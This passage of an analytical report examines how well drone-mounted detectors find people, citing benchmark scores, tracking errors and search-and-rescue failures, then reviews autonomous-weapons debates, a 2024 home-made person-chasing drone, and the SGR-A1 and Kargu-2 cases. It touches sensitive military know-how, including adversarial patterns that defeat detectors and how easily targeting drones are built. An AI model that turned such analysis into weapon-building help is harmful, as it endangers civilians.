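Detectors are scored by mAP under COCO's rules, except that they may output up to 500 boxes per image because the scenes are so crowded. One street scene in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (Islam, 2026) contains 317 labelled objects, 280 of them smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

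The winners of the first three competitions scored 31.9, 29.6 and 34.6. The 2020 winner still scored below 25 on "person". Zhu and colleagues also ran standard detectors on a separate test set that anyone can use, and the best scored 23.4.

Scores have risen a good deal since 2020. On VisDrone's 548 validation images, Dome-DETR, a leading detector of 2025, scored 40.5, and a detector by Islam, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, scored 48.4. Islam's detector scored 37.6 on the public test set, which is 14 points above the best figure from 2020 but 11 points below its validation score. Many papers report only the validation score, so readers who don't check which images a paper used can easily overestimate how well a detector performs.

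### People compared with cars

A detector's average score over ten categories is a poor measure of how well it finds people. In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a range of recent detectors on VisDrone and scored each category separately. YOLO26-L, the second-largest model in the current YOLO family, scored 61.8 on cars, 28.4 on pedestrians and 18.4 on people who were neither standing nor walking. The team's own detector, LiG-DETR, scored 64.4, 34.9 and 27.5 on the same three categories.

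*A text-guided vision model for enhanced recognition of small instances* (2026) reports precision and recall for a test set whose object counts match VisDrone's validation pictures. Its detector found 73.6 per cent of 14,064 cars but only 21.0 per cent of 5,125 "people", and 48.9 per cent of its "people" boxes were right. That works out at about 1,080 people found, 4,050 missed and 1,120 wrong boxes. Some of these errors are probably less serious than they look, because if the detector labelled a seated man "pedestrian", the benchmark would count both a miss and a false alarm even though the detector had found a person in the right place.

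Size explains much of the difference in detection accuracy between cars and people. From straight above, a car covers about eight square metres and a standing adult about 0.15, so the car takes up roughly fifty times as many pixels. People also change shape when they bend, sit or carry things, while cars are rigid.

The comparison with ground-level photographs is rougher. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues report that one detector, Cascade R-CNN, was about half as accurate on VisDrone as on COCO and PASCAL VOC. Another, Faster R-CNN, lost about 30 per cent on TinyPerson, where most people in the pictures are extremely small. Domain shift, to which they attribute these losses, can't be the whole explanation, because YOLO26-L had trained on VisDrone's own pictures and still averaged only 29.4, whereas even the smallest YOLO26 scores 40.9 on COCO. The two benchmarks have different categories,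 so these figures only suggest the size of the gap, and none of them measures accuracy on people alone.

### How many pixels a person covers

Drones took the pictures in HERIDAL, a dataset for mountain rescue research, from 40 to 65 metres up, and most are 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) puts the resolution at about 2 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a picture 4,000 pixels wide covers about 80 metres.

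A standing adult seen from straight above is about 50 centimetres across the shoulders and 30 centimetres from front to back. At 2 centimetres per pixel, that is 25 by 15 pixels, or 375 of the picture's 12 million. Someone lying stretched out, 1.75 metres long, covers about 88 by 25 pixels.

Many detectors shrink an image before processing it. At a width of 640 pixels, each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, and the standing adult measures 4 by 2.4 pixels, or about ten pixels in all. If the drone doubles its height, the adult covers only two or three pixels. At that size, limbs and faces are not visible, and a box that is off by one pixel can fail the overlap test.

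People in VisDrone are often this small or not much larger. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of the benchmark's objects are under 32 by 32 pixels and about 5 per cent are under 8 by 8. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) reports 68 per cent under 32 by 32. The difference may be because the two papers use different totals.

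Accuracy falls steeply as objects get smaller. A version of Islam's detector that uses less computation scored 71.0 on VisDrone's large objects, 56.7 on medium ones and 36.0 on those under 32 by 32 pixels. On another aerial benchmark, AI-TOD-v2, the full version scored 11.1 on people smaller than 8 by 8 pixels.

### Angle, crowds, light and blur

From above, a person looks like mostly head and shoulders, a shape that is rare in ordinary photographs. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed someone walking along a trail with the camera pointing straight down, then ran a small YOLO model trained only on COCO. The walker was among the model's 16 highest-scoring detections in 88.5 per cent of the samples at about 9 metres, but never in more than 18 per cent at 60 metres and above.

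Versions trained on mountain rescue pictures showed the reverse pattern. One ranked the walker among its top 16 in 92 per cent of samples at 117 metres but in only 4 per cent at 9 metres. The test used one walker at one site, and the company that employs Venkat and Anjali paid for it. It also can't separate the effect of viewing angle from that of apparent size. *Archangel* (2022), a benchmark from the US Army Research Laboratory, aims to let researchers study errors from viewpoint, distance and image quality separately by recording the drone's position and people's poses.

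Trees, roofs and other people can hide parts of a body from the camera. VisDrone's annotators recorded whether each object was not hidden, up to half hidden or more than half hidden. Zhu and colleagues warn, without giving a measurement, that removing a detector's duplicate boxes in dense groups also deletes most of the correct ones. They suggest drawing one large box around such a group and adding a count. That would be enough for a traffic planner, but the output would no longer mark individuals.

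Zhang and colleagues measured how light and weather affect detection by sorting VisDrone's pictures by conditions, training detectors only on the cloudy ones and testing them on the rest. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) over all ten categories, not for people alone.

| Conditions | YOLO26-L | LiG-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, as in training | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| Dusk | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Sunny | 20.6 | 28.4 |
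| Fog | 21.5 | 26.7 |
| Night | 13.5 | 22.0 |

On objects under 32 by 32 pixels, YOLO26-L scored only 4.6 at night. Its score fell slightly more in sunshine than in fog, even though sunshine should make things easier to see. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar pictures rather than poor visibility, although the sunny pictures may also show streets where objects are harder to detect.

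Motion blur is the least well measured of these problems. Zhu and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of drone video, because the camera usually moves while it records, but they don't measure its effect separately.

### New places

Domain shift also affects detectors trained on aerial pictures when they are used somewhere new. Benchmarks can hide this if their test pictures overlap with their training pictures. In one redistributed copy of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training pictures. They also examined HIT-UAV, a set of infrared drone pictures. Its standard split puts frames that appear to come from the same recording in both the training and test sets. On that split, their own small detector found 32.7 per cent of people. When they kept whole recordings apart and aimed for the same rate of false alarms, it found 12.3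 per cent. They call this comparison exploratory, and it doesn't separate the effect of the overlap from other differences between the two splits.

Their finding about thresholds matters more for anyone who would rely on a detector. They set YOLO's confidence threshold to produce a chosen number of false alarms at one location, then applied the same threshold at locations new to the detector, where it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many. In these tests, the error level chosen for one location did not hold at others. An owner would learn the real error rate at a new location only after using the detector there, and only if someone checked its output against what was on the ground.

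### Keeping hold of one person

Tracking from a drone is harder than tracking from a fixed camera, because every box in the picture shifts when the drone turns. Zhu and colleagues tested a tracker of the SORT family, which does not correct for the camera's motion. On 17 test videos it switched labels 3,629 times, missed 112,954 objects and produced 80,845 false ones, counted frame by frame. In the 2020 competition, which scored entries on whole paths, the best entry scored 79.1 on cars and 56.9 on pedestrians.

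Counts of label switches have fallen. *JitTrack* (2026) lists 1,590 for ByteTrack, a popular later tracker, on VisDrone videos. But it also lists 194,984 missed objects for ByteTrack, and a tracker that misses many objects has fewer labels to switch. JitTrack itself scored 53.1 out of 100 on IDF1, which measures how consistently each object keeps the right label.

Most of the remaining tracking errors start when an object disappears from view. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) gives five examples with vehicles. In four, the vehicle kept its label after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board or a toll-station roof. In the fifth, the vehicle was out of sight for 50 frames, about two seconds of ordinary video, and came back with a new label. *HDST-GNN* (2026) shows ByteTrack swapping labels after pedestrians pass behind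 something, and also when the drone changes height. *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions* (2026) introduces a benchmark for abrupt flight, a newer subject of study.

### Search and rescue

Much of this research is meant to save lives. Nguyen and colleagues observe that most aerial datasets that label only people are intended for search and rescue. HERIDAL covers wilderness in Croatia and Bosnia, and SeaDronesSee covers swimmers. *Drones4Good* (2023) collected 311 aerial pictures for disaster relief, from countries including Germany and Nepal, and labeled about 10,000 people in them. *SaRNet* (2021) came from a search for a paraglider pilot missing in the western United States. More than 500 volunteers marked possible sightings in satellite images during that search.

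Detectors have done much worse in real searches than their benchmark scores would suggest. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) examines how computer vision performed on footage from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, who disappeared while hiking in Japan in 2023. According to Venkat and Anjali, the detector had found 84 per cent of the people in the HERIDAL benchmark, and 79 per cent of its boxes there were correct. On 18,759 frames from the search, it produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

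There have been successes too. Manzini and Murphy cite a case study in which rescuers in south-eastern Poland used such a system to find a lost person. Venkat and Anjali describe a 2021 experiment in which a drone with a heat camera found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people stayed still and were warmer than their surroundings.

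In their own flights, at heights from 60 to 117 metres, they filmed someone sitting or lying still in ordinary clothes. YOLO included this person among its top 16 detections in at most 7.5 per cent of samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100 per cent at 90 metres. The samples were small, but the pattern suggests that YOLO could miss a lost hiker who is lying still in dull clothes. In a war, it might detect aid workers and road crews more easily than soldiers, who are less likely to wear bright vests.

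A law could forbid certain uses of software that finds people in drone footage, but banning the software itself would be very hard, because nothing in a model or its training images shows whether its owner means to rescue people or attack them. Military and civilian research also use the same data. For *FlyPose* (2026), Farooq, Brenner and Stütz of the German armed forces' university in Munich trained on VisDrone and other datasets, and published a dataset of their own. A ban on making or sharing such models would first affect mountain rescue teams and lifeguards, while an army could keep making them in private.

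### What a false alarm costs

Zhu and colleagues argue that evaluations should weight errors according to how the detector will be used. In rescue, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an operator's time or, at worst, sends a team up the wrong slope, while a missed hiker may die. Rescuers therefore have good reason to set a low threshold and accept many false alarms.

In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, YOLO found 45 per cent of the people at new locations and produced 0.87 false detections per picture. At that rate, the 18,759 frames from Japan would have produced about 16,000 false detections in a search for one woman. Many would have been the same object, such as a rock, in successive frames, and a volunteer could have dismissed them. If a weapon attacked whatever its detector marked, nobody would check the detections first, and some of its mistakes could not be undone.

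Precision also means something different in a rescue than in an attack. The benchmarks count a box drawn correctly around any person as a success. This suits a rescue team, which has reason to check nearly everyone the software finds, but in an attack, correctly detecting a civilian may be the worst outcome.

### Printed patterns

In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, printed a colourful pattern on cardboard. When someone held it in front of their body, a YOLO detector stopped detecting them, although they were in plain view. Other researchers later put such patterns on clothing.

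These patterns tend to work best on the detector their makers tested, and distance, viewing angle and folds in the cloth can all weaken them, so they would be poor protection for anybody. They are more interesting as evidence about reliability. The detector responds to visual features that usually accompany people, and a picture can disturb those features without hiding the person. A benchmark score is an average over scenes in which nobody was trying to fool the software, whereas people in a war can be expected to try. Nor can the score be used to predict which particular scenes the software will fail in.

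### Which barriers are shrinking

Limited onboard computing is the constraint that is easing fastest. In the 2018 and 2019 competitions, most video object detectors processed fewer than ten frames a second on a desktop workstation. Farooq and colleagues' system now detects people and estimates their poses in about 20 milliseconds on a computer the drone carries.

The most accurate detectors still need far too much computation to run on a small drone. Islam's detector needs almost 13 trillion arithmetic operations per picture, about 150 times as many as YOLO26-L, and takes 180 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. More detailed pictures generally require more computation. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the width and height of one detector's input pictures, its computation rose almost sevenfold. A small drone therefore can't yet match the highest VisDrone scores by itself, although faster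 chips will probably close some of the gap.

Small figures are slowly becoming easier to detect as cameras and detectors improve, but the smallest remain very difficult. Trackers also lose fewer labels than they used to, though most of the improvement is over short interruptions.

There is much less evidence of progress in detecting people who are hidden or in unfamiliar places. Three years after the search in Japan, Nathan and colleagues released pictures from a police search over forest, taken from about 300 metres. Venkat and Anjali report that a recent YOLO model failed on these pictures, and that software that looks for unusual colours was right in less than 3.5 per cent of its detections. Faster chips don't help when leaves cover most of a person, because the camera hasn't captured the covered parts.

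## The person-chasing drone of 2024 and the film that preceded it

Detectors work much better close to a person than from high above, and the drones in *Slaughterbots*, the best-known film about autonomous weapons, attack at close range. The film, which came out in November 2017 and lasts just under eight minutes, shows palm-sized drones that recognise people's faces and kill them. In March 2024 two engineers said they had made a small drone find and chase people after a few hours' work. Their drone suggests that one part of the film's scenario, using a camera to find a person, has become easy, though the argument over the film was mostly about the other parts.

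### The film

The film opens with a sales presentation in which the head of a fictional company shows an audience a tiny drone that dodges, recognises a face and kills a mannequin. He says that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city and that nobody can stop them. In the news reports that follow, unknown attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and student activists. At the end, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, appears as himself and says there is still time to prevent this.

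The film was Russell's idea. He told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a senior US defence official had assured him there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never worried about that, and he decided that a video would explain his actual concern better than another talk. He wrote a one-page outline. The production company, Space Digital, came up with the sales presentation, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, paid for the film. The drones are entirely computer-generated.

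Russell was worried about scale. A thousand piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, but one person could launch any number of autonomous ones. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that small autonomous weapons would therefore become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction that could kill all the members of an ethnic group in a city. An attacker could also go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon. Russell has come to think that campaigners made a strategic mistake when they concentrated on machines killing civilians by accident.

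The film premiered in Geneva at a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real. The Russian ambassador called the subject science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The institute released a sequel in 2021. In the sequel, drones and armed robots kill protesters and police, help bank robbers and assassinate scientists. Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) calls it "horrific".

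### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the film's best-known critic. He had earlier led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

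He accepted that the technology existed. His objection, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, was to four assumptions about how people would use it:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No defence against them works.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise large, coordinated attacks.

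Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a ban would help. He argued that terrorists can turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, much as they can drive cars into crowds, because the underlying technology is everywhere. He was also unsure whether a ban would cover the film's drones, which kill fairly selectively.

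Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. They also thought that the history of arms control contradicted his pessimism about bans, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer was wishful thinking.

Russell had made a version of the historical argument in his interview with Crowder, a few weeks before Scharre's essay appeared. He said that chemical weapons are easy to make, but nobody mass-produces them because a treaty forbids it and chemical companies have to check who their large customers are. He argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise keep large quantities off the market. He knew of no effective defences.

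The chicken wire seems to solve only part of the problem, since it might protect a window but not a crowd in a street. The comparison with chemical weapons also has a weakness, because an order for 500 tonnes of a nerve-gas ingredient looks suspicious, while an order for 500 camera drones may come from a company that films weddings.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would react to it. Russell expected that non-state groups would find it easier to make autonomous weapons in small quantities. The main dispute was about attacks with many thousands of drones. Scharre noted that someone had just sent 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and that attackers had used three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red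 Sea. He predicted larger attacks with more autonomy, but thought it unlikely that non-state groups would reach a scale that anyone could reasonably call mass destruction.

### The demonstration of March 2024

On 2 March 2024, Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur and engineer, posted a video on X of what he called an "AI-controlled homing/killer drone". Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* (2024) relays his account. Wenus had first wanted a drone that would chase people "as a game". He and another engineer, Robert Lukoszko, then set up a small commercial drone to find people with an object detector and fly towards them at full speed. They said they had added face recognition that worked at up to 10 metres, and that the work had taken "just a few hours". The drone was unarmed, but Wenus warned that someone could arm hundreds like it, and that big public events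 had no defences against them.

Wenus calls himself an "open source absolutist", meaning he believes in always sharing code. He also identifies with "e/acc", a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible because it expects the benefits to outweigh any harm. But he said he would not publish the code for this experiment.

Unlike Joseph Redmon, who left the field after YOLO had spread, Wenus decided to withhold the code while it could still be kept within the project. This kept the finished product from people who could not have written it themselves, but it can't have done much to stop competent engineers if the work really took a few hours. Wenus also expected AI coding assistants to make such software easier to write, and they have improved a lot since.

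### What the demonstration proves

The evidence is the engineers' own claims and a video they chose to post. Live Science does not name the detector or give test conditions or a success rate. The video doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how well the drone would have worked in a crowd or poor light. People playing a game also have little reason to hide.

Close range makes the task much easier, as Venkat and Anjali's trail flights showed. Camera drones that automatically follow and film a cyclist or skier had already been on sale for years.

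Face recognition worked only within 10 metres, a distance someone walking briskly covers in about seven seconds. Further away, the drone's software could establish only that a person was there. A drone looking for one individual would therefore have to approach other people to identify them, which the drones in the film don't have to do.

Even so, the central claim is easy to believe, because the detector, the face recognition and the drone all existed already. The "few hours" don't include the years other people spent developing them. In 2017 Russell guessed that within a few months he could produce a drone that would fly into a building, find someone by their face and "give them a rose or something like that". That task is harder, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress, but both suggest that such systems can be built quickly. Two engineers can now do the perception step without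 help from a state or an arms company.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence about the rest of the film. Scharre and Russell disagreed about mass production, swarm coordination and defences, but Wenus and Lukoszko did not mass-produce anything, coordinate a swarm or test their drone against any defence. Their drone mostly confirms what Scharre and Russell both already accepted in 2017.

It also shows little about dependability. Russell told Crowder that a weapon of this kind would need to be only 90 per cent reliable, and that "even 50 percent would be fine". That may be true if failure means that the drone misses and nobody gets hurt. But a person detector can also lead the drone to the wrong person. An army that takes the law seriously can't accept many failures of that sort, while an attacker who doesn't care who dies can accept nearly all of them and so can use far worse software.

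### Which weapons spread first

*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, by Paul O'Neill, Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge, separates home-made weapons from the ones armies buy, and uses three categories. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in February 2024.

| Category | Who can get it | Likelihood of spread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
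| "Minimum viable product": home-made from commercial technology | Almost anyone, including non-state groups | Highest | Fragile, and minor for a modern army unless used in large numbers |
| "Military off the shelf": bought ready-made | Anyone with enough money | High | Greater, especially in large numbers |
| "Boutique": complex systems built against specific threats | A few wealthy states | Low for now | Most destabilising |

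The drones in *Slaughterbots* would be "military off the shelf", because a company manufactures them in bulk. The drone of March 2024 is closer to the home-made kind, which is much less powerful, so treating the 2024 video as the film come true confuses the two categories. But O'Neill and colleagues mainly assess the danger to armed forces, and a weapon too weak to threaten an armoured brigade could still do terrible harm at a market.

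The simplest weapons are also the least likely to comply with the laws of war. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful before they use it. A careful army would also test the weapon where it meant to use it, train the operators and keep it away from places with many civilians. These steps take time and money, and a drone will fly at a person without them. Someone building at home will probably start with a free detector, whose only category for people is "person". The cheapest version is therefore the least discriminating, unlike the film's drones, which kill the people their owners chose.

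This is only a tendency. Armed groups in a civil war are obliged to spare civilians, as governments are, and a group could in principle limit a crude weapon to places where no civilians were present. A state can also use an expensive weapon unlawfully. A terrorist who wants to kill civilians doesn't need a detector that can tell them from soldiers.

People who can build an autonomous weapon may still have little reason to use one. RUSI calls the spread of these weapons "inevitable", but adds that a weapon spreads only if it offers its users some advantage, and that advanced conventional weapons are still better in many areas. Russell made a similar point about small groups in 2017, saying that human pilots were more effective, so anyone with a few dozen drones "may as well" have people fly them. By that reasoning, autonomy becomes attractive only when there are too many drones to pilot, and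 most terrorists could not field that many. The war in Ukraine has since given armies other reasons to want autonomy, some of which could eventually apply to armed groups too.

The Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law and human rights, considers the spread of autonomous weapons "under-addressed" in international talks, even though those talks began in 2014. Its *New Report Highlights Risks Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2024) announced a study by Leif Monnett of which autonomous weapons spread, to whom and how fast.

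In late 2019 Tegmark brought together supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at his house in Boston, and they discussed banning weapons below a minimum size. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The ban would have let major powers keep their autonomous submarines and tanks. Russell thought the ban would be better than nothing, but he expected a black market to emerge. Such a ban would do more to prevent mass production than to stop someone with a hobby drone.

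### Use by armed groups up to late 2026

It is still an open question whether any armed group has used a drone that chose its own human target. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) describes four simultaneous attacks by Islamic State West Africa Province on Nigerian forces in late October 2025, in which armed drones played a key part, but armed drones usually have a pilot.

The most suggestive recent claim is in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), which reports that Boko Haram, another Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. AI in combat could mean anything from asking a chatbot for advice to letting software steer a drone, so the report alone doesn't establish that the group has autonomous weapons. StrategyPage's *Terrorists Use AI to Build Better Weapons* (2026) claims that Houthi rebels in Yemen have been designing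 a guided rocket with consumer electronics. This is unconfirmed, and guiding a rocket doesn't require software that finds people.

Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to help terrorists mainly with propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and doubts that it will transform terrorism overnight. American police chiefs are more worried. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) discusses a September report in which the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, warns that AI and cheaper drones are a growing threat to American towns. According to the report, New York's police log about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month, and the authorities seized hundreds of drones near World Cup matches that summer. The New York figure is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because the city forbids most drone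 take-offs and landings, so even a tourist taking pictures can break the rule. The seizures suggest that large events are less defenceless than Wenus said in 2024, at least against people who fly drones where they are forbidden.

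## The SGR-A1 sentry gun and the Kargu-2 in Libya

Arms companies were building weapons that detect people long before two engineers made a small drone chase people. One is the SGR-A1, a stationary robot with a machine gun that South Korea developed to guard its border with the North. In 2021, many news outlets linked another, the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, to the first killing by an autonomous weapon. People still disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire without an operator's order and whether the Kargu-2 ever attacked without one.

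### A sentry for an emptied border

Thousands of South Korean soldiers guard the demilitarised zone, a strip about 250 kilometres long between the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 to take over some of their work, since a robot does not get tired or bored. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes pattern-recognition software that distinguishes humans from animals and other objects. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the robot can spot someone two miles away by day and one mile away at night, warn them aloud, and fire at up to 800 metres.

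The software could not tell a soldier from a civilian, but that seemed to matter very little in this zone. Velez-Green writes that the zone is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, and that most North Korean refugees have to escape through China. Samsung's engineers therefore programmed the robot to treat any human there as an enemy. By keeping civilians out, the two armies had in effect settled people's legal status beforehand, so the software only had to detect a person.

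Not everyone in the demilitarized zone is an enemy. South Korean farmers live in Daeseong-dong, a village inside it. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), a weaker source, reports that border sensors in a year-long trial failed to detect refugees as well as North Korean troops trying to cross. A soldier may also cross to defect. Samsung partly allowed for this by making the robot able to recognise signs of surrender, such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows a test of the robot with a "surrendering" soldier. But someone who is wounded, or who doesn't understand the warning, may not make the right gesture.

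### Whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

There are two common ways for a human to control such a gun. With a human "in the loop", the gun alerts an operator and waits for an order to fire. With a human "on the loop", it fires by itself unless the operator stops it.

Samsung told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to use a key before pressing the SGR-A1's fire button, and a spokesperson said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill*, on a trial that year, also describes people controlling the weapons from a remote command centre.

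A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research concluded that the gun had an autonomous mode, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations said the same. Velez-Green also cites the leader of Samsung's team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, and infers that the robot could make that decision itself. The word "should" is weak evidence for this, because an engineer could also use it about a robot that had no such ability.

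Velez-Green accepts that the question is unresolved, but adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an autonomous mode because of the bad publicity. If so, their denials are weak evidence. Both descriptions could also be true of the same machine with different settings. TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* mentions experts who thought an operator could alter the robot to make its own lethal decisions. None of these accounts describes the gun shooting at a real intruder.

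Velez-Green would prefer the autonomous version. He argues that an operator watching several robots could not approve every shot during a mass attack, so guns that fired by themselves would make a North Korean invasion more likely to fail and might deter one. He concedes that an operator would probably switch off a malfunctioning robot only after it had shot at least one innocent person. His case therefore depends much more on the zone being empty of civilians than on the quality of the software. He would allow such guns only where armies can keep civilians away, and thinks they would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border.

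### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone made by STM, which Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) describes as a state-owned company. It is a loitering munition, an aircraft that can wait over an area before it dives into a target and explodes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists its range as 10 kilometres and its flight time as 30 minutes.

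In early 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognised government fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar, which were attacking Tripoli. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the UN group monitoring the arms embargo on the country, is 548 pages long. Its only description of how the Kargu-2 attacked is in a short section on how illegally supplied weapons had changed the war.

The Panel wrote that, after the government went on the offensive, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

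By writing "or", the Panel avoided attributing any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It described how the weapons were programmed, but did not say that one had attacked in Libya with nobody controlling it. Even a drone with no data link may not have chosen its own target, because a person can enter coordinates before launch and the drone can strike whatever is there. The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for something, but the Panel did not say whether they searched for people or vehicles, or how they recognised them.

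*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, criticizes this lack of technical detail. UNIDIR thought the drones could probably pick out moving objects and perhaps tell people from cars. If they only locked on to a target and followed it, they would be closer to heat-seeking missiles.

The Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentioned "significant casualties", which The Verge, in an article reprinted by Rešlová in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took to be among Haftar's forces. In the Panel's report, the phrase directly follows a mention of those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refers to the systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, noted that the fighting also involved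 howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

The Panel based this section of its report on confidential military contacts, UN reporting, published analyses, social media and its own analysis. It did not list a drone's software or flight records as sources. Its members travelled to Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. When they asked Turkey about arms supplies, it either did not reply or did not reply in detail.

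### What the manufacturer said before and after

The best evidence that the Kargu-2 could attack by itself comes from STM's advertising. Bode and Watts found that, before the UN report, the company had promoted "both autonomous and manual modes" and software based on deep learning. In a 2018 video, the drone appears to identify a parked pick-up truck and then strikes it. STM also said its machine-learning software helped the drone attack targets including vehicles and people.

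After the report, STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. STM also stopped calling the Kargu-2 autonomous in its brochures. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed the wording without changing the drone.

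In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denies that the drone attacked autonomously, but says that Turkey has the technology to field such a capability. A company has reason to exaggerate autonomy when seeking buyers and to play it down when accused of an unlawful or shocking attack. The advertising therefore makes it likely that the drone had an autonomous mode, but doesn't show how well the mode worked or whether anyone used it in Libya.

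Kargu exports continued after the publicity. OECD's *Turkey’s STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025) records a foreign sale of an anti-armour version.

### How the report became a "first killing"

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but it drew wide attention only in late May, after the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that if an autonomous attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. An NPR story carried by Connecticut Public (2021) had a headline about the "first battlefield killing", although its text noted that the UN report did not explicitly say anyone had died. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating as fact that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers,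 and only later included the words "if confirmed".

Other outlets changed the claim about autonomy. The Daily Star's *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed* says the UN report stated that the drones had been in "autonomous mode", a phrase the Panel did not use in its account of the attacks. The headline of The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* adds "without being instructed to", although programming a drone to attack is a kind of instruction.

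By 2025 some writers had stopped qualifying the claim. Hearne's *Terminators* (2025) calls the operation the first known case of killer robots sent to "track, target, and kill human beings", and dates it to 27 March 2020, the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive. The Panel gave no date for any attack by a Kargu-2, and listed 27 May as the date it identified the drone's transfer to Libya.

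Kallenborn had been more careful, saying in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction—they’re here and should be of concern* (2021), "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people." He added that it was capable of doing so.

It is also debatable how new an autonomous attack by the Kargu-2 would have been, since Israel developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives at their source, in the 1980s. Kallenborn answered that a child walking down a street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

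### Why a past strike is hard to prove autonomous

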